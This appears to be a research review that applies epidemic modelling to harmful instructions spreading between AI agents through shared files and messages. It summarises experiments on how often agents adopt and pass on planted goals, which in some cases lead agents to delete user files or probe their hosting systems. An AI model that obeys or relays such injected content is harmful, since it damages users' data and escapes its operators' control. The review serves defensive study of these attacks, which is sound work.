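| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 100 / 93 / 93 / 76% |

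The second and third columns differ because some assistants kept the goal but lost the instruction to spread it. In an epidemic model, only assistants that can pass the goal on count as infected. Goals that threatened security spread somewhat less well, reaching the fourth hop in 8 to 39 percent of runs, depending on which model the assistants ran on.

A lack of exposure to infected files limited the spread more than resistance to the harmful goal did. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the goal 69 to 100 percent of the time, but only 18 to 55 percent of the files that clean assistants read were infected. If the lowest values of both ranges occurred together, reading one file would infect a clean assistant about 12 percent of the time. Many chains of infection broke when an infected assistant wrote a new file without including the harmful content. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro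 reproduced the goal in 83 to 86 percent of new files, and the other two models did so about half as often. Infected assistants showed no measurable forgetting over 15 time steps, so forgetting does not explain the broken chains.

The share of infected files changes during an outbreak because it depends on how many assistants are already infected and what they write. A simulation should therefore not use the 18 to 55 percent as a fixed value. The modeller should enter the chance that an infected assistant writes an infected file and the chance that a reader adopts the content, then use the simulation to calculate how often clean assistants encounter infected files.

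Many chains stopped only because the run ended, which makes the raw figures for later hops too low. The researchers corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known. If ten runs reach the second hop and four go no further, the raw continuation rate is 60 percent. But if three of those four ended too soon to tell, the method counts only the fourth as having died out, which gives 90 percent. The researchers treated a chain as cut off if every assistant held the goal, or if the run ended within three time steps of the chain's deepest hop.

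The correction made a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 65 of 69 runs were cut off. An estimated 85 percent of its chains would have reached the seventh hop. The chance of a chain continuing for one more hop was 98 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, 84 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and 71 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These estimates assume that the interrupted chains would have been about as likely to continue as the others and would not have run out of clean assistants.

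The study measured the deepest hop that any branch of an outbreak reached, so its figures are not transmission probabilities for each contact. If an infected assistant exposes four others and each adopts the goal half the time, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent. Using 94 percent as the probability for each contact would greatly exaggerate the simulated outbreak.

The next experiments used three larger settings of 30 assistants each, with one run per model in each setting, for 12 runs in total. Every run started with three harmful files. The share of assistants that adopted the goal was 90 to 100 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77 to 97 percent with Kimi-K2.6, and 60 to 80 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The longest chain had eight hops. Of the 42 assistants that never adopted the goal, 25 had read no file known to be infected.

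The early R, for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, was 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6. These figures are rough, since each is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's R would be about 1.4.

The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, although an R above 1 normally produces exponential growth. The users' schedule determined when assistants could read or write, and a typical infection took ten time steps to cause the next. In a group of 30, uninfected assistants also soon became scarce. AI agents that message one another without waiting for a user might spread a failure much faster, so a simulation of them should not assume linear growth.

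The sizes of these outbreaks also depend on how the researchers designed the settings. They placed 65 to 80 percent of assistants within three hops of a starting file and gave every assistant at least two separate routes of exposure, so that outbreaks would not easily die out. The results show that long chains can occur in such a network, but not how common they would be among real users.

The greatest limitation is that, in the main experiments, infected assistants sent their new files to a server run by the attacker, which put a fresh copy of the harmful instructions into each one. The researchers argue that the assistants still did the copying, because the assistants wrote the goal into the file before contacting the server. But the server repaired mistakes that would otherwise have built up with each hop, and the method fails if an assistant cannot reach outside servers.

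Without the server, the researchers tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A starting file infected 21 percent of assistants. The infection reached the first hop in 38 percent of runs, the second in 30 percent, the third in 12 percent and the fourth in 5 percent. Infected assistants left the harmful content out of 32 percent of their files at the first hop and about 65 percent at the next two. The different model and a smaller effort to find effective instructions may explain part of the gap from the main results. Still, someone who simulates an accidental failure should start from these lower figures, because nobody would be running a server to repair it. Even these figures may be too high, since the text was designed to spread.

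### Superspreading and chance extinction

In the 12 larger runs, 53 percent of infected assistants infected no one, while the top 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. Late infections exaggerate this pattern because an assistant infected near the end of a run has little time to infect others. Among assistants infected in the first 30 time steps, 43 percent infected no one and the top 20 percent caused 62 percent of transmissions.

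People can become superspreaders because they carry more virus or because they meet more people, and the number of contacts varies widely. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that 13.7 percent of people in a British survey had more than 20 contacts a day before the pandemic, compared with 0.4 percent during the first lockdown.

Differences in how widely the assistants were read seem to have mattered most. All the assistants in a run used the same model, and the three that infected the most others (19, 16 and 12) were the most widely read in their runs. Being well connected did not make an assistant more susceptible. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93 percent of the well connected and 92 percent of the others adopted the goal.

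Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k. Suppose each individual has their own expected number of infections they cause, and these expectations follow a gamma distribution with mean R. The number that each individual actually infects then follows a negative binomial distribution, as *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains. A small k means that a few individuals cause most infections. As k grows, the expectations converge on R and the number infected approaches a Poisson distribution, so individuals differ only by chance. The fitted k was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-5.6 Luna it was over 1,000, so that model showed no superspreading beyond chance.

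With R and k, a modeller can calculate how often an outbreak dies out by chance. Let q be the probability that a chain from one seed eventually ends, assuming that clean individuals never run out. The chain ends if the seed infects nobody, or if every individual it infects starts a chain that also ends. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the general equation, and the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer. For the two distributions it becomes:

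Poisson: q = e^(−R(1 − q))

Negative binomial: q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))^(−k)

With an R of 2, the Poisson equation gives q = 0.20, and the negative binomial equation with a k of 0.5 gives q = 0.64. Most of the difference arises at the first step, where the seed infects nobody 14 percent of the time in the Poisson case and 45 percent in the negative binomial case.

Even with three separate seeds, all three die out 26 percent of the time in the negative binomial case and less than 1 percent of the time in the Poisson case. A modeller should therefore report both how often simulated outbreaks die out and the average size of those that do not.

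Estimates of k depend heavily on whether the records are complete. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* finds that k comes out about ten times higher if researchers leave out the cases at the ends of chains. Those cases may have infected nobody, or investigators may have missed the people they infected. Researchers could use logs of AI agents to distinguish these possibilities, but only if the logs also cover agents that read an infected file and didn't become infected.

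### Files as a second population

Contact diaries are of little use for infections that spread without people meeting. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it is difficult to capture spread through contaminated objects with diaries. For a disease carried by mosquitoes or dirty water, modellers add the carrier to the simulation. Models with and without a carrier can share much of their description of people. *Agent-based modeling of the COVID-19 pandemic in Florida* started from a model of dengue, which mosquitoes spread, and needed only minor changes to that model's synthetic population.

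Files can carry infection between assistants, as mosquitoes do between people. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote an infected file at time step 5. The file directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 time steps. Counting the later infections that these led to, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Most infected files spread the infection faster, with a median of 3 time steps between writing and infection. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the chain of infections from one starting file produced no new infections for 23 time steps, then reached five more assistants because its files were still in circulation.

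When an assistant resists infection, the file it read can still infect later readers. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the first assistant to read one of the starting files never adopted the goal, but three others that read it later did. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. Similarly, if an infected assistant's memory is reset but its files remain, the next one it reads can infect it again.

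The simulation needs a list of files as well as a list of AI agents. Each file is either clean or infected. When an agent reads an infected file, a random draw determines whether the agent becomes infected. When an infected agent writes or edits a file, another draw determines whether the file becomes infected. Agents and files need separate recovery rates, because resetting an agent and cleaning or deleting a file are different events.

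R is then the number of files an infected agent infects multiplied by the average number of agents each file infects. Suppose an infected agent writes three infected files before someone resets it, and each file infects 0.5 agents on average. R is 1.5, so the outbreak can grow. Some modellers count agent-to-file and file-to-agent transmission as separate generations and would report the square root of 1.5, about 1.22. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but anyone comparing studies has to check which version each one uses.

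Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, uses the square-root version in a two-population model of contaminated training data. AI models publish text, some of it ends up in collections of training data, and later models learn from it. Repeated training on such text can make models worse, a problem known as model collapse. Wang treats data collections as one population and AI models as the other, each with susceptible, infected and recovered members. Contaminated models infect clean collections, and contaminated collections infect clean models. The threshold formula is:

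R0 = √[(βD × βM) / ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM))]

Here D stands for data and M for models, β is the rate of infection, γ is the rate of recovery, and μ is the rate at which old collections or models go out of use. Wang's baseline values give an R0 of 2.62, and the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give 1.10 and 6.63. The main rates have weak foundations:

| Monthly rate | Baseline value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
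| Infection of data (βD) | 0.216 | A trend through six estimates of how common AI text is, plus the assumed rates at which data recovers or goes out of use |
| Recovery of data (γD) | 0.099 | Detectors catch about 85% of AI text, and about 12% of platforms use them |
| Infection of models (βM) | 0.340 | How often developers retrain models, multiplied by the share of training data that comes from the web |
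| Recovery of models (γM) | 0.060 | An estimate of how often developers retrain contaminated models on clean data |

The recovery rate for data is especially doubtful because multiplying 85 percent by 12 percent gives the share of AI text that detectors might catch, not the share that people remove each month. Wang calls the scenarios illustrative and does not claim to have measured the real R0.

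Wang measured damage along single chains of training. In 192 training runs, successive copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from different mixtures of real text and the previous copy's output. Wang scored each copy by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. On encyclopedia text, perplexity stayed at about 33.5 over seven generations of purely real data, rose to 35.9 when half the data was synthetic, and reached 126.9 when all of it was. These results show that more contamination does more damage, but Wang did not measure how often models contaminate data collections or how quickly either population recovers.

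Wang also compared the equations with an individual-level simulation that used the same rates. When most models were connected to most data collections, the equations explained about 97 percent of the variation in the simulated epidemic. When a fifth of the models had ten times the usual traffic, they explained only 29 percent. This is a good reason to simulate AI agents and files individually if a few files have most of the readers. The high agreement in the first case isn't evidence that the rates are right, because the equations and the simulation used the same ones.

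## Measuring how readily AI agents pass a failure on

A contact network shows which AI agents could infect one another, but a simulation also needs the probability of infection at each contact. Epidemiologists can seldom infect people on purpose, so they usually estimate this probability from who fell ill after meeting whom. But researchers who study AI agents can expose an agent to harmful content in a sealed test, record what it does, reset it and repeat the test as often as they like.

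*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,250 such trials on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents that keep their own files and exchange messages. The researchers reset the whole test environment before each trial so that no trial could affect the next. With 450 trials for each of five models, the margin of error from chance is at most about five percentage points. The larger uncertainties come from what the researchers counted as an infection and how closely the test resembled real use.

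### What counts as infected

A case definition is the rule epidemiologists use to decide who counts as a case. If the definition requires a fever, it misses people who carry a virus without symptoms, although they may still infect others. AI agents can also pass a failure on without showing signs of it themselves.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, distinguished carriers from infected agents in an early epidemic model of AI agents. They simulated a harmful image spreading among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. An agent that had saved the image was a carrier, and it counted as infected only if it also produced a particular harmful text word for word. In some runs the image kept spreading quickly while the number of infected agents stayed low or suddenly dropped. Many carriers had produced something close to the harmful text, but they weren't counted as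 infected because it wasn't an exact match.

In each trial, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the target stored the harmful content in its configuration file, acted on the content after a restart, and included it in a later message to others. Their headline success rate counts only trials in which the target did all three.

| Model | Stored the content | Acted on it | Passed it on | All three |
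|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

An agent can pass the content on without acting on it, so a simulation of spread should use the fourth column. For Kimi-K2.5, that means using 55 percent instead of the headline rate of 40 percent. The gap widened when the researchers stopped four of the models from running unapproved commands. Those agents could no longer act on the content, so the headline rate fell to zero, and a simulation based on it would predict no outbreak. But 75 percent of targets still stored the content and 70 percent still passed it on.

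The Tencent study's harm rates are also unsuitable as transmission rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate table of transmission rates for each kind of infection, such as a lasting change to an agent's files or the execution of harmful code. It also splits the transmission probability into three factors: the chances that the content arrives, that it works on the recipient, and that it lasts. Researchers who place harmful content directly in front of an agent set the first factor to 1. If only a third of such messages reach their target in real use, the true transmission probability is a third of the measured one.

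### A team of six agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can persuade one another to adopt an idea and spread it further. In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a workspace and a list of programming tasks, and each had 30 turns. One of them, the seed, could only send messages. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The harmful ones were the supremacy of a particular country and the supremacy of AI over people.

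At the end of a run, the software notified each agent that its context was about to be erased and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as infection. This strict rule measures conviction more than spread. On the whale scale, an agent that retold a story about whales and passed it on scored 1, although an epidemic model would have to count that agent as a transmitter.

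The rule also depends on agents using their memory files. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to resist the AI welfare idea because it did not write to memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited capability. They had tried two other methods. Scoring the full record of a run gave noisy results because agents sometimes voiced the idea to others without properly adopting it, and asking questions afterwards confused some models.

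The AI supremacy idea infected agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign ideas generally spread better and also infected agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even infected agents rarely did anything dangerous. In 20 trials of the AI supremacy idea with Gemini 3 Flash, agents only once went as far as probing the cloud system that hosted them.

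Adoption depended heavily on the shape of the network. When the seed could message everyone, much of the spread came directly from the seed. Adoption was low when the seed could message only one agent, which could then message the rest, because the idea usually stopped spreading at the second hop. Counting only the seed's direct infections can therefore badly mislead a modeller. A seed that infects all five teammates has a count of 5, but if none of them could infect anyone else, the outbreak would end after one generation even in a larger population.

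### A chain of pairs

The second experiment tested later generations of transmission. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The software then erased the conversation, so the infection could survive only in the agents' files. Another model judged whether the clean agent's files reflected the content and would probably lead the agent to spread it in its next session. This case definition suits an epidemic model much better than a score for conviction does.

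The researchers kept the number of pairs the same at every hop, because following every infected agent would soon have required too many runs. With ten pairs, for example, if two clean agents became infected, each met five new agents at the next hop. The share of clean agents infected at each hop is an estimate of the transmission probability, p.

Some of the content told agents to carry out an action, from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. After a small drop at the second hop, this content spread at a nearly constant rate. Its success depended on where the infected agent had stored it:

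| Infected agent | Share of later infected agents | Infected its partner | Failed to pass the content on | Partner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Content in its instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Content only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The agent can edit its instruction file, which the software loads at the start of every session. Agents with the content in that file tried to pass it on 77 percent of the time, and about 71 percent of those attempts succeeded. Agents with the content elsewhere tried only about 31 percent of the time, and roughly 55 percent of those attempts succeeded. The overall rates of successful transmission were therefore about 55 and 17 percent, and most of that gap arose because agents with the content elsewhere raised the subject less often. As with shared files, a simulation therefore needs separate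 probabilities for passing the content on and for adopting it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a simple rule: an infection tends to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the condition R > 1 rearranged. If p is 55 percent, 1/p is 1.8 and two partners are enough, but if p is 17 percent, it takes six. With the two kinds of infected agent in the proportions above, p is about 50 percent and two partners are only just enough. Partners count only if they are uninfected and the agent meets them before someone resets it. The rule describes an average, so even with p at 55 percent and exactly two partners each, an infection that starts with one agent dies out by chance about two thirds of the time.

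An agent's susceptibility depended heavily on which AI model it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when it was the seed, it refused the content, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, though less so when its instruction file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the AI supremacy idea in the coding team. An epidemic model therefore has to let each AI model's susceptibility vary with the kind of content.

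Agents with coding tasks spread the content less, mostly because infected agents continued with leftover work instead of passing it on. Agents also trusted messages less when the software presented the conversation as part of a social network. All these rates come from content that the researchers selected for its ability to spread, mainly on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates for an accidental failure are probably lower.

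A short paragraph in the instruction file warning agents about ideas that promote their own spread gave near-total protection. The researchers then tried more than 150 versions of content on Claude Haiku 4.5 to overcome the warning, and none got past the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the content.

Written warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*. The strictest rules that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent across four models. At 37 percent, an agent with five contacts would still infect 1.85 of them on average. Those rules told agents to distrust outside content and protect their configuration files, whereas the more successful warning described self-spreading ideas directly. The models and the harmful content also differed, so the wording may not explain the gap. Until someone tests the same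 warning in both settings, a modeller should try a wide range of values for its effect.

### Content that changes as it spreads

AI agents, like people, often change a story when they pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone. They then questioned the agent to find out whether it still held that idea.

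With some starting texts, the original idea faded while the infection rate stayed about the same. In one chain, a call for AI rights turned into a custom of taking other agents seriously and recording that they had existed. In another, a message about American dominance turned into a remark about the hardware and operating system that the agents ran on. Agents had blended the content with their default instructions, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable to them. Content that agents copied word for word changed less.

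A failure can therefore remain infectious while its harm fades. A simulation can represent this by recording whether each infected agent can infect others and whether it still holds the harmful version. To use invented figures, suppose each infected agent infects 1.2 others and the harmful version survives 80 percent of transmissions. Each generation of infected agents is then 20 percent larger than the last. But an agent with the harmful version passes that version to only 0.96 others on average, so it slowly dies out. After ten generations, only about 11 percent of newly infected agents hold it.

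Changes can also make content more infectious. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four pieces of action content through 20 hops, then tested each surviving version on 50 new pairs. For two of the four, some altered versions spread better than the original. A transmission probability measured at the first hop may therefore be too high or too low for the tenth.

How far harmful content spreads also depends on how agents pass it on. In *AgentWorm*, agents could share it as a link, as an add-on or in their own words. Out of a maximum of five hops, the average chain reached 4.8 with add-ons, 4.1 with links and 3.0 when agents used their own words. With each retelling, the instructions became vaguer and sounded less authoritative.

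*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can pass on a preference for an animal without mentioning the animal. The researchers gave the first of six agents a liking for a three-digit number that, in the model they used, also made the agent more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The agents then talked in a chain, each with the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, so any effect on later agents had to come from the rest of the text.

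When the animal was a lion, the first agent named it 427 times as often as an agent that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often, both averaged over ten numbers. These multiples make the effect seem larger than it is because the usual rate was very low. The most effective number made the first agent name lions 1,386 times as often as usual, and since no rate can exceed 100 percent, the usual rate was at most 0.07 percent. The sixth agent therefore named lions in at most about 0.2 percent of its answers on average.

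Talking about random numbers also made agents name lions more often. Compared with that control, the chosen numbers raised the rate about 20-fold in the first agent and twofold in the sixth. The effect was still statistically significant in the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals tested. The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents answer factual questions more or less truthfully. Accuracy differed between these two groups of numbers by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third.

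A bias like this has no natural case definition. Four of the six agents were infected if "infected" means naming lions at least three times as often as the control, but only two were if it means at least six times as often. Giving each simulated agent a strength of bias that falls with every hop would be better than classifying it as infected or not.

### Taking apart one epidemic calculation

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 AI agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the headline rates of 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5 gives 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle while almost all agents are still uninfected.

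They also assumed that operators clean a fixed share of infected agents in each cycle, and that a cleaned agent can catch the infection again at once. The outbreak then levels off when cleaning balances new infections. If k is the number of contacts per cycle, s the success rate and c the share cleaned, the formula is:

share infected = 1 + ln(1 − c) / ln(1 + k × s)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. With 5 percent cleaned per cycle, the result is 95 percent infected for Kimi-K2.5 and 97 percent for Minimax-M2.5. With 50 percent cleaned, it is 37 and 58 percent. Most of the inputs are assumptions:

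| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per contact | 0.40 to 0.84 | Measured in 450 trials per model, with up to three attempts in each |
| Recovery without outside help | None | Measured: the content survived five restarts in all 90 trials |
| Contacts per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Share cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |
| Immunity after cleaning | None | Assumed |
| Pattern of contact | Even mixing | Assumed |
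| Number of agents | 40,000 | The OpenClaw project's usage data |

The projection that nearly every agent stays infected depends mainly on how little cleaning the researchers assumed. Even large changes to the success rate barely alter the result with 5 percent cleaned, but they alter it a great deal with 50 percent cleaned. In the 50 percent case, the original success rate of 40 percent leaves 37 percent of agents infected. Kimi-K2.5 gave in on the first attempt 22 percent of the time, and using that rate lowers the infected share to about 7 percent. It passed the content on in 55 percent of trials, and using that rate raises the share to about 48 percent. If the success rate stays at 40 percent but there are two contacts per cycle instead of five, the outbreak dies out.

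The researchers state that any R0 above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, and they report R0 values of 2.0 to 4.2. But those values count new infections over a single cycle, whereas R0 should cover the whole time an agent stays infected. In this model, infections grow if (1 + k × s) × (1 − c) is more than 1, where k is the number of contacts per cycle, s is the chance that a contact passes the infection on, and c is the share of infected agents cleaned each cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, with a reported "R0" of 2.0, one infected agent becomes three after a cycle. If operators then clean three quarters of them, 0.75 remain on average and the outbreak shrinks. With one contact per cycle and 5 percent cleaned, the "R0" is only 0.4, but one infected agent becomes 1.33 on average and the outbreak grows.

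Zhang and colleagues also calculate the ratio of the infection rate to the cleaning rate, which is the number to compare with 1. It is between 21 and 32 with 5 percent cleaned. *Agent Smith* used a similar threshold two years earlier. In each round of its simulation, an infected agent had a one-in-two chance of being the partner that could infect the other. If an agent in that role succeeds with probability β and an infected agent recovers with probability γ per round, the infection persists only if β/2 is greater than γ. The infected share of agents then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, for example, 75 percent of agents end up carrying the image.

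Even a correctly calculated R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because a chain from one seed can die out by chance and agents may contact the same agents repeatedly. If an agent always talks to the same five others and infects 84 percent of them in the first cycle, it has on average fewer than one left to infect in the second. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that real groups of agents share servers and login credentials, so their infections are not independent, and that defenders change their behaviour during an attack. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a suspicious request.

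### From 30 agents to 40,000

The tests with real exchanges between capable agents are small. The coding team and the chain in *Thought Virus* had six agents each, and the largest settings in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had 30. In a team of six, each agent can infect at most five others, so the test cannot detect a superspreader that would infect 19. Such a test also ends before the later hops, where content has had time to change.

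*Agent Smith* simulated a million agents by simplifying almost everything else. All the agents used the same model and met at random. To save computing, the largest run began with 1,024 infected agents instead of one. According to the paper's equation, starting with one would have taken only about 14 more rounds if every transmission succeeded and no agent recovered. But 1,024 chains of infection are very unlikely to all die out by chance, so the run did not test whether a single infected agent would start an outbreak.

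Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for spread in a real population on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. After removing a large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts from before mid-March 2026. In about 2,000 of these posts, some 400 accounts tried to spread something resembling a mind virus. The researchers found no clear chain of transmission from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with closely matching schedules wrote most of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions to repost, but their activity stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped. The posts therefore appear to have come from a common source and spread at most one step beyond it. A mock religion attracted more independent activity, although people, rather than agents, may have spread some of it.

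The researchers also built a local copy of the site. In private conversations, action content had infected about half of all partners, but on the copy, no content that relied on agents' own posts spread past the first infected agent. Unrelated posts distracted the agents, and reposts diluted the message. Only a script that directly overwrote the agent's files had partial success. A transmission probability measured in one-to-one conversations could therefore greatly overstate spread on a busy forum, so the modeller should measure a separate value for each layer of the contact network.

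Measured rates also go out of date quickly. *AgentWorm* tested Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but by September 2026 *Share-Borne AI Virus* was testing Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two studies don't show whether the newer models are more resistant, because they used different harmful content and settings. The contrast between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much the rate could change when a company switches its agents to another model, even one from the same developer.

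A company can deal with this by running a fixed set of tests on each new model before deployment. A model that resists well needs few trials. With five contacts per infected agent, R exceeds 1 only if the transmission probability is above 20 percent. Fourteen independent trials without an infection show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is lower than that. With 50 contacts, the threshold falls to 2 percent, and showing that the probability is below it takes 149 trials without an infection. These results apply only to the content tested, so the company also needs to add new examples as they appear.

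## Setting the speed and limits of spread: what computer worms show

Records of computer worm outbreaks cover populations thousands of times larger than the groups of AI agents in most experiments. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines on its own, whereas a computer virus needs people to spread it by sharing a disk or opening an attachment.

Epidemic models of software go back to 1991, when, according to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), Kephart and White modelled computer viruses on a random network with one-way links, so one machine may be able to infect another but not the reverse. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) found viruses to be far rarer than many people had claimed. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in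 real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The successful ones grew more slowly than exponentially, which would make sense if people exchanged software mainly within small circles. Worms, however, can spread without people exchanging software.

### Code Red and the logistic curve

In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable machine it reached. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread with one equation:

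da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that are already infected, t is the time in hours, and K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start. As the outbreak grows, more of the vulnerable machines that an infected machine finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − a) new machines per hour. If K is 1.8, the infected share grows by 1.8 percentage points an hour at 1 percent, 45 points an hour at 50 percent, and 1.8 points an hour again at 99 percent. The infected share therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time. While few machines are infected, their number doubles every ln 2 / K hours, or every 23 minutes if K is 1.8.

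The equation assumes that all infected machines work at the same speed, choose targets at random and stay infected. Because no machine recovers, the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine whenever K is above zero, and there is no threshold at R = 1. Ignoring recovery is reasonable only when a worm spreads much faster than people can repair machines.

The curve fitted Code Red fairly well. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the number of probes that one organisation received each hour, and a K of 1.8 gave what they call a reasonable first approximation. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 new ones a minute. Growth was exponential from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. Later the count fell below the curve because people had repaired or isolated some machines and the worm was programmed to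 stop spreading at midnight.

Two later reports on another worm, however, give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes instead of 23. Over five and a half hours of exponential growth, a 23-minute doubling time multiplies the number of infections by about 20,000 and a 37-minute one by about 480, so a modeller who uses Code Red's speed should try both.

K can also be hard to interpret. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, the best-fitting K was 0.7, or 39 percent of the July value. Since the worm was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. But Moore, Shannon and claffy probed a sample of the machines infected in July and found that only about a third had the patch when the second outbreak began. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of that outbreak, 77 percent of the July figure.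 Filters or disconnected machines might explain part of the gap, but we cannot tell which from the growth rate alone.

An earlier version of Code Red spread only linearly. Because of a mistake in its random number generator, every infected machine tried the same lists of addresses, so most attempts reached machines that others had already tried. The number of infected AI agents could also grow slowly if they all post to the same few places. In the shared-file experiments, user schedules similarly kept growth roughly linear.

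### Slammer and the limits of the network

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply from the addresses it tried, unlike Code Red, which had to wait for replies. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

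These figures are enough to calculate K directly. There are about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, so an infected machine making 4,000 random attempts a second would find about 0.07 of the 75,000 vulnerable machines each second. That gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. (The report's initial rate of 7 per minute is the number of doublings, which corresponds to a K of about 4.9 per minute.) The calculation is less accurate for Code Red. At the observed 11 attempts a second, it gives a K of 3.3 per hour, nearly twice the fitted value. A K calculated from contact rates therefore needs checking against an actual outbreak.

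Slammer's spread followed the logistic curve at first, then abruptly fell below it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm's traffic filled the available connections and caused some networks to shut down. After about three minutes, the worldwide total levelled off at a little over 55 million infection attempts a second. About 14,000 machines could have produced that total at the early rate of 4,000 attempts a second each. Once 75,000 machines were sharing the same capacity, each averaged only about 730 a second. On the logistic curve, 90 percent of vulnerable machines would have been infected in under three minutes, but the measurements establish only that this happened within ten minutes.

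The assumption that K is constant failed. A modeller can fix this by capping the total number of contacts per time step and dividing them among the infected individuals. AI agents could face such a cap if they share computing power or if their provider limits requests per minute. Without the cap, a simulation fitted to the first minutes of an outbreak could greatly overestimate later spread.

### What a delay costs

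While an outbreak grows freely, a delay of length D multiplies the number of infections by 2^(D / doubling time). Growing from one infection to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. The table applies this to Slammer, Code Red (using the slower of its two estimates), and a hypothetical outbreak that doubles every five days.

| Doubling time | From 1 to 100 infections | From 1 to 75,000 | Effect of responding an hour later |
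|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 56 seconds | 2.3 minutes | The outbreak is over |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 4.1 hours | 10 hours | 3.1 times as many infections |
| 5 days (invented) | 33 days | 81 days | 0.6 percent more |

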